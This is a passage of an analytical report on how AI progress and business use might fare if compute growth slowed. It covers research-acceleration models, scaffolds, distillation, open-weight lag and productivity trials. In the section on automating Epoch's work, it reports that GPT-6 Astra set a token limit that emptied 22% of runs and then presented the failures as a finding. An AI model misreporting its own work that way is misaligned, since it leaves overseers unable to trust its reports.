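|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12× | 12× | 12× |
| 2× | 6× (28% slower) | 4.6× (39% slower) | 3.5× (50% slower) |
| None | 3× (56% slower) | 1.7× (78% slower) | Growth fades toward zero |

The training experiments described earlier don't settle which column is most accurate. The switch to Transformers helped much more at large scale, but contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun kept finding improvements on a fixed set of eight chips.

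Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the fully dependent case. Becker works at METR, whose time horizons they set out to forecast. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. F is the unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast efficiency improves. λ sets how much more experiment compute speeds this up, and the larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Over time, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

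Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If the model is right, and training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons.

The model also implies that the time horizon should follow a power law in training compute when models of several sizes are trained by the same method. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single exponent fitted both families well, although the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

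One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. It projects that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for the 80% rate because models would reach it later, so more of the progress toward it would come after the slowdown.

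The forecast's dates are probably too late. METR now finds that time horizons are doubling about twice as fast as in the trend the forecast extended, while compute growth did not double. Growth in time horizons can evidently speed up for a while without faster growth in compute, as seems to have happened when developers scaled up reinforcement learning. But the two growth rates may still be roughly proportional in the long run, once such one-time gains have run out.

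### Whether AI researchers could make up the difference

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments depend so heavily on compute that extra researchers, human or AI, would make little difference. If this assumption is wrong, AI could get around a compute limit by finding better methods, which would produce better AI that could find still better methods.

Cunningham and colleagues model this loop and ask when it would lead to a "self-sustaining acceleration," in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

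r × u × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort. They set it at 1, because both have been roughly tripling each year. The last term, c, is the number of points the ECI rises when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, which they estimate at 6.5. The middle term, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

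The best available estimate is that programmers become about 9% more productive with each point a model gains. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the measured benefit of AI to programmers was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

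The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 9% is more than half of the required 15%. Much of the difference between the two estimates could come from how one counts the engineers' gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labor is only part of the cost of research, and they cite an estimate that it makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If only that third becomes four times as productive, the gain per point falls to about 3%, a fifth of the threshold. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, it falls to about a tenth of the threshold.

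A loop below the threshold can still reduce the effect of a compute limit. If its strength, r × u × c, is 0.6, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Naam estimates a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would give a total of only 1.1% to 1.25%. The loop amplifies gains from hiring more people or adding compute for experiments, so if those inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow. Naam argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace, since ideas get harder to find.

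AI models that do research also need compute to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The chips that run these models are not available for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra labor can substitute for research compute, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of the paper's model gave conflicting answers, so the question remains open.

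Even a strong loop could run into a bottleneck. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 100 times as efficient would cut total compute by just under half. AI may therefore bring a burst of progress that ends when the parts it can't improve use most of the compute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time needed to go around the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer could shorten training runs only by making them smaller or more efficient.

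Not everyone expects these limits to hold. Dwarkesh Patel predicts superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), even though he has long argued that current models are less productive because they learn poorly. Two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that bottlenecks might cut an acceleration short, but that they didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

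More recent evidence suggests that the loop is stronger, though probably still below the threshold. At 15% per point, a gain of 16 points would have to make researchers about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Anthropic's staff have since informally estimated a twelvefold speed-up, but they were using newer models with higher scores, and the threshold rises to twelvefold at a gain of about 18 points. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, but the company's compute was also growing quickly during that period, so the estimate can't show how much AI researchers would achieve if compute stopped growing.

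## Tests of how far existing models can be improved in use

If compute growth slowed and no stronger base model arrived, people could still get more out of existing models by changing the software around them, training them a little further, or transferring their abilities to smaller models that cost less to run. Researchers have measured gains from all three, though mostly on benchmarks rather than inside companies.

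### How people improve a finished model

A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a command line. When the model requests a tool, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Some scaffolds also test the model's work or have a second copy of the model review it.

Retrieval supplies information that was not in the training data. The scaffold searches a collection of documents, such as a bank's internal policies, and puts the relevant passages into the model's input. The parameters stay the same, so the bank can update its documents at any time without retraining the model.

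Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. A company collects examples of its own work, such as customer emails and the replies it approved, and briefly continues the model's training on them. It has to repeat this whenever it switches to a new model.

Distillation produces a smaller model, which needs less compute for each token, by training it on a stronger model's answers.

### Gains expressed as training compute

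These techniques help with different tasks, which makes their benefits hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts the benefits to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means a model without the technique would need five times the training compute to do as well.

A small model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, math and dates. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped as much as increasing the model's training compute more than 20 times.

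| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that splits up tasks and learns from mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
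| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 on science, over 67 on math | 10% | Same |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. The gains are also narrower than those from additional training compute, which tends to improve a model at almost everything. Some techniques worked only once models were large enough, and nobody knew how large the combined gain from all of them would be.

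The numbers are mostly out of date as a guide to what can still be gained. Developers have since trained reasoning and tool use into their models, so a company that tells a 2026 reasoning model to think step by step won't get another ninefold gain.

### Lohn's cost curve

In *Scaling AI* (2023), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared spending more on training with making better use of an existing model. Lohn started from OpenAI's results for models of different sizes on 23 problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, then converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and extended the resulting curve.

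On Lohn's curve, a $10 million model would have a pass rate of about 64% on HumanEval, and a $100 million model 74%. A $1 billion model would reach only about 80%, and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. But a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming had already set the record of 94.4%. By the same curve, a model without such adaptation would have to cost over a quadrillion dollars to match it.

The quadrillion figure only illustrates how flat the curve is, because it lies at least ten million times beyond the most compute-intensive model in the data. The curve also covers just 23 problems from one difficulty level, while the record covers the whole benchmark, on which plain GPT-4 scored 67%. Adapting GPT-4 cut failures on the full benchmark from 33% to 5.6%, removing about five in six. On the curve, 10,000 times as much training compute would remove about two in three, so the comparison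 still favors better use of the model by a wide margin.

Better use can require much more compute, however. On HumanEval, the LATS agent in the table above used about 80 times as much inference compute as simple prompting. That may be worthwhile for one hard problem but far too much for a million routine emails. Programming is also an unusually favorable case, because a scaffold can run the code to check whether it works, which it can't do with a marketing plan.

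Lohn expected that adapting a larger model would bring further gains, so companies didn't have to choose between building larger models and adapting them. He also saw early signs that diminishing returns were making developers reluctant to spend more on scale, but their compute budgets have grown enormously since then.

### One model under several scaffolds

More recent studies keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on a software-repair benchmark. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested eight models on long workflows in several languages, using up to four scaffolds for each model. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

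| Model | Type of task | Weakest scaffold | Strongest scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Software repair | 23.2% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software repair | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multilingual workflows | 61.2% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual workflows | 69.8% | 92.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Multilingual workflows | 78.1% | 79.0% |

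Both Opus models in the multilingual test did best in Claude Code, their own developer's scaffold, and worst in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code beat the newer Opus 4.8 in Codex, so the right scaffold could matter more than a new model. But a company already using Claude Code had nothing to gain from switching scaffolds, while the new model would have raised its score by 12.6 points.

In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% better in Anthropic's scaffold than in the benchmark's own, although the comparison covered only ten scenarios. The paper suggests that models may do better in their own developer's scaffold because they trained in it.

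Some of the largest differences come from using a general-purpose scaffold for specialized work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a programming scaffold and 34% in a general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. According to the paper, public scaffolds differ in too many ways for these results to show which component was responsible. The paper also describes an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a preregistered comparison of five models on general assistant tasks, in which the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

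Other tests found much less improvement. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 36 AI research tasks. The scaffold changed a model's best score from three attempts by at most 0.035, and the models always ranked in the same order. The average over three attempts changed by up to 0.055, so a good scaffold mainly made results more consistent.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, so switching to the second would halve the cost per solved task without a new model. GLM-5.3, however, used about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

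*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) comes closer to ordinary business use. It tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in 156 cases, under five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, accuracy ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the scaffolds. But one small Qwen model got 82.1% of cases right when it had to retrieve the policy by searching and 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work. That is nearly two-thirds fewer errors, which could decide whether a bank can use the model at all. Retrieval was the worst scaffold for this model but the second-best for one of the others, so a company can't simply adopt the scaffold that does best on average.

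### Whether gains from scaffolds last

The software-repair scores suggest that these gains can level off. GPT-4o scored two-thirds higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, but Opus 4.5 scored almost the same in a very elaborate scaffold as in one with about 100 lines of code. The Opus 4.5 comparison covers only two scaffolds, and newer models can still depend heavily on their scaffold, since Opus 4.8's scores on multilingual work varied by 22 points across scaffolds. Gains seem most likely to level off on tasks that developers have trained for extensively.

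New models can also absorb what a scaffold used to contribute. In the banking test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored from 84.6% to 92.9% depending on the scaffold, while its successor's scores did not differ significantly between scaffolds. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company trained the successor on artificial tasks with many different tools and formats so that it would work well in any scaffold. This is consistent with absorption, but the evidence is thin, because the banking test gave only suggestive evidence that the scaffold's effect differed across the four models (p = 0.07).

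Scaffold gains and model gains partly overlap because developers can build techniques that work in scaffolds into their models. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation* argues that outside researchers who build systems on existing models therefore also drive progress in the models. Developers could keep adopting these techniques for a while if the frontier stalled, because DeepSeek's approach relies on better training data and doesn't require a larger base model.

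A stall might also lead more companies to build on existing models. A company that spends six months on a scaffold or a fine-tuned model today may find that a new release does the same job without it. If no new release were coming, that work would stay useful for longer. The gains would probably be large on narrow tasks and smaller elsewhere, as with the fine-tuning on science text, which was equivalent to over 67 times the compute on math but about five times on science more broadly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive business automation and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields.

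### The falling price of a fixed ability

Existing abilities also become more useful as they get cheaper, because companies can then apply them to work that wasn't worth the cost before. The thirteenfold yearly fall in price that Roodman found on tests of math, science and games of skill equals a fall of about 47% per quarter. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this price fell about six times as fast as the price of compute, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the drop.

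In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond's science questions with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question. This is one of the more dramatic examples, with the price falling roughly 80-fold per year, far faster than the average.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline, by a factor of five to ten a year, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and programming. They attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and economic forces such as competition.

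Lohn's analysis offers a rough check on the factor of three. If developers follow the Chinchilla recipe, the cost of running a model grows with the square root of its training cost, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs about ten times as much to run. If compute efficiency also improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the cost of running a model of fixed ability would fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. This is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found, although developers no longer follow the recipe closely.

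The rate probably differs by task because some abilities fit into small models more easily than others. Lohn suggests that answering questions on any subject may take many parameters to store the facts, while a narrower skill may need far fewer. Prices may also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, since the first such model is rarely efficient.

Users get most of these savings by switching models. Zhu found that the price of any one model fell by only about 10% a year, so a company that never changed its model would save little. If the frontier stalled, developers could still train cheaper models at the existing level, but some sources of savings would disappear, because competition can't push prices below cost for long and small models would have no better ones to learn from.

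### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models are important to the deployment argument because nobody can withdraw them. A company that has downloaded one can keep running and fine-tuning it even if the developer goes out of business.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of leading open models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched their scores on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so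 the true gap could be longer.

The lag also depends on the kind of task:

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the third from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a similar lag in cybersecurity of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

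Epoch AI equates a four-month lag to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the figure for private benchmarks is probably a better guide to how a model will do on a company's own work.

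Open models don't always save money. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges half as much per token for the model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people assume, because those companies are rapidly cutting their prices for any given level of ability.

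Small open models can be enough for many purposes. In July 2023, Lohn found that the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model had 25 times as many downloads as the largest, although both were free. The downloads show that many people will give up some ability for a model that is easier to run, though they don't represent all demand, because users with the hardest problems may have been paying for closed models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

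### What distillation can and can't copy

Distillation is one way for smaller and cheaper models to catch up, but researchers have disagreed about how much it transfers. Lohn says that in 2023 a Stanford team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, called Alpaca, on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged it comparable to ChatGPT. Other researchers then found that it had learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge, and later methods narrowed the gap again. Lohn thought distillation would work best for narrow tasks.

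A more basic limit is that distillation needs a stronger model to copy. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a common view that distillation can help a follower catch up but not take the lead. He disputes that Chinese developers depend on it, pointing out that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. Moonshot also credits the previous version, K3, to its own design work.

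Moonshot may still have used distillation. It could have collected outputs before the defenses were in place, and it has an obvious reason to deny copying. But Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Copying alone is unlikely to have put it ahead of two of the leading models, so followers could probably make some progress even if the frontier stopped advancing.

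AI products could also keep improving for a time after a stall. OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models that outperform anything they sell, and they could distill these into cheaper products without training anything larger. The products could improve this way until they matched the internal models.

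## Workplace tests of how much the model matters

A model with a better benchmark score is worth paying for only if people get more done with it, or if it can take over a job that the old model couldn't finish. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has most directly tested whether people get more done. In two randomized experiments, Merali gave professionals models trained with very different amounts of compute and measured the speed and quality of the professionals' work.

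### Translators

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through freelance websites. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They did the first text without help. For the other five, they were randomly assigned one of 13 models or no model. Three more experienced translators graded the work out of seven, and high grades earned a bonus.

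Access to a model cut the average time per text by 31%, from ten minutes to just under seven. Among the models, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. It also raised earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and bonuses, by 16.1%.

An old model already delivered much of this benefit. By Merali's trend line, a model trained with about 10²³ FLOP would give 55% of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the study, which took roughly 100 times as much compute. A tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half of the translators 21% of their time but the faster half only 5%, so an agency with expert staff would have had less reason to upgrade.

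### Consultants, analysts and managers

A second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks included correcting a report on investing in Greece, analyzing an A/B test and making slides. They earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for work graded five or higher out of seven.

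| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Change in time per tenfold compute | −12.3% | −6% (not statistically significant) |
| Change in grade per tenfold compute | +0.25 points | None detectable |

Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. Training compute grew about sixfold a year across the models, and each tenfold increase cut task time by 6%, so compute accounts for 4.8% a year. Merali therefore attributes about 56% of the gain to compute and the other 44% to better algorithms and users' growing experience.

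These percentages are uncertain. The margin of error for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute runs from a 16% fall in time to a 6% rise. The yearly estimate also treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% is the benefit of having any AI at all.

On analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade the quality of what the models produced alone. Those grades rose by half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above six. But people who worked with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved weak models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse, even though many could have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

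Some tasks, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, required other software. Newer models brought no clear gain on these tasks. But the participants had only text chatbots with very limited access to tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about today's agents.

Merali projects that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by labor's share of costs (57%) and by the average gain on each task. Merali starts from a gain of 81%, the measured rise in earnings per minute from having any model, and assumes it will grow to 175% by the middle of the decade as models improve. If models stopped improving and the gain stayed at 81%, the same calculation would give about 9%, nearly half of the projected benefit.

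The 81% figure is probably too high, though, because it compares the gain with a baseline that Merali adjusted for profession and task. The unadjusted averages, $0.98 a minute without AI and $1.47 with it, give a gain of 50%, which would lower the 9% to about 6%. Average time fell by only 6%, which could be due to chance. Earnings per minute can rise much more than that because a few very fast finishers pull up the average.

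### Experienced programmers

In a 2025 trial, METR studied experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, whereas Merali's participants worked on problems that were new to them. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

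In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most tended to be left out of the trial. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Some developers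 ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken.

The change among the returning developers is far larger than 8% a year, but better models are only one possible cause. Over the same months, developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and Codex and getting more practice with AI. METR compared work done with and without AI, and never varied the model while keeping the tools the same. With only ten returning developers and such wide intervals, some of the change may also be chance.

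### Work that a model has to finish alone

In all of these trials, a person could correct the model's mistakes. The model's ability should matter more when it has to deliver the finished product itself, and two benchmarks test this on paid work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one workplace test, which OpenAI built. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts then compared a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

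AI systems did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced at about the same time in *Remote Labor Index*. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reports that the best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. GPT-5.2, which scored 71% on GDPval, later also scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

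Both benchmarks use professional work as the standard, so the gap must come mainly from the kind of work. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. The freelance projects include jewelry designs, animated advertisements and architectural plans, for which an agent has to operate graphical software and inspect the result. One weak part can also make a whole project fail. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model that didn't match it.

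Project length explains less of the gap than METR's time-horizon tests would suggest. In those tests, agents did worse on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports no such decline across its projects. Agents finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

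Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen fast. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder give 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the rise came from a better scaffold, in which a second agent criticizes the work and sends it back for revision. However, Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 even though both ran in Claude Code with this addition. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, because it costs more per token. If frontier progress had stalled in October 2025, businesses would have had very little to deploy for this kind of work.

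Price matters here as well as ability. Trying an agent first makes sense if

p × V > c + r

where p is the chance that its work is acceptable, V is what a professional would charge, c is the cost of running the agent and r is the cost of checking the result. For Fable 5 and an average project, p × V is about $95. The Center for AI Safety allowed it up to $150 per project, so an attempt that used the full budget would lose money even if checking were free. If the price of running Fable 5 fell by half, the same attempt would cost $75 and could pay for itself, as long as checking took less than $20 of someone's time. Falling prices could therefore open up some of this work even without a better model. The estimate is crude, because many attempts cost less than the cap and a client could choose the projects most likely to succeed.

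Checking is also hard to automate. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the projects, the agent ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted.

### Passing a test and being usable

Automated tests can check much of the work in programming, but code that passes them is often not good enough to use. METR (2026) studied code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 of these changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

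Maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and METR's estimate of one-half already allows for this. Some of the rejected AI changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's style. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

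The study covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newer ones had fewer problems. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. Tests can also reject good code that solves a problem in an unexpected way, as OpenAI points out, but METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

Epoch AI ran a similar comparison on its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding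 about the models it was testing.

A model that scores 65% doesn't save 65% of the labor, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. But a small improvement can have a large effect if it makes checking mostly unnecessary. Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the company has since partly automated that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next pair of leading models also fell short of the employee standard.

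### What can spread now and what has to wait

Whether an existing model is good enough for a task seems to depend on how easily a person can check and fix its output. A translator can fix a clumsy sentence in seconds, and an analyst who knows the subject can correct a draft report much faster than they could write one. Routine charts and small code changes are similar, provided that someone reviews the code. Existing models are good enough for companies to extend these uses for years. A better model would make the work a little faster, but Merali's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a model at all.

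Better models matter more for jobs such as animation, 3D design and planning research. A half-right animation may be worth almost nothing to a client, and finding the flaw in a badly planned experiment can take as much skill as planning it properly. Companies can use AI for parts of these jobs, but they can't yet hand most of the jobs over to it.

The analyst firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from fields such as chip design, law and trading, where it expects the best models to earn the most. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the top model scored just 12% at launch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) adds that many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. If these findings are right, a stall in AI progress would cost developers much of the revenue they hope to earn from experts, while ordinary office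 use would continue with cheaper models.

Business users turn to better models when they can get them. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines customers' requests around three model releases. Between April and November 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests grew 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Use of these models also tended to grow faster in departments that do the kinds of work where GPT-5.6 had improved most on GDPval, but the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, which could easily be chance. Request counts also don't measure how much more customers would pay for the better model, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result.

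### What short trials miss

Merali timed people on tasks of ten minutes to an hour, within jobs that otherwise stayed the same. The effect on a whole firm could be smaller. If such tasks fill a third of a consultant's day, saving 8% of the time on them frees less than 3% of the day. A report finished sooner may also still wait a week for a manager's approval.

It could also be larger, because a firm can change who does what. Merali's participants lowered the quality of the best models' work to their own level. A firm that noticed this might ask analysts to check the facts in the model's reports instead of rewriting the reports, which could raise quality without a new model. Nobody in the experiment could reorganize the work this way.

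Some users already work in ways that a single-task trial can't capture. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. More than 10% of users had at least three agents running at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026.

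However, measures of output from such workplaces are hard to interpret. The typical OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not show that the company got 13 times as much legal work done. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers became more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much less than eightfold.

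A better trial would follow whole teams for months and let them reorganize. METR has considered assigning AI access by developer instead of by task, but it expects that even more developers would refuse to take part, since half would have to give up AI entirely. Giving some teams last year's model and others the newest one might avoid that problem and would come closer to measuring what businesses would lose if frontier progress stalled.

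## Surveys and company accounts of business use

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Most come from people describing their own workplaces, and they differ largely because surveyors ask different people and define use differently.

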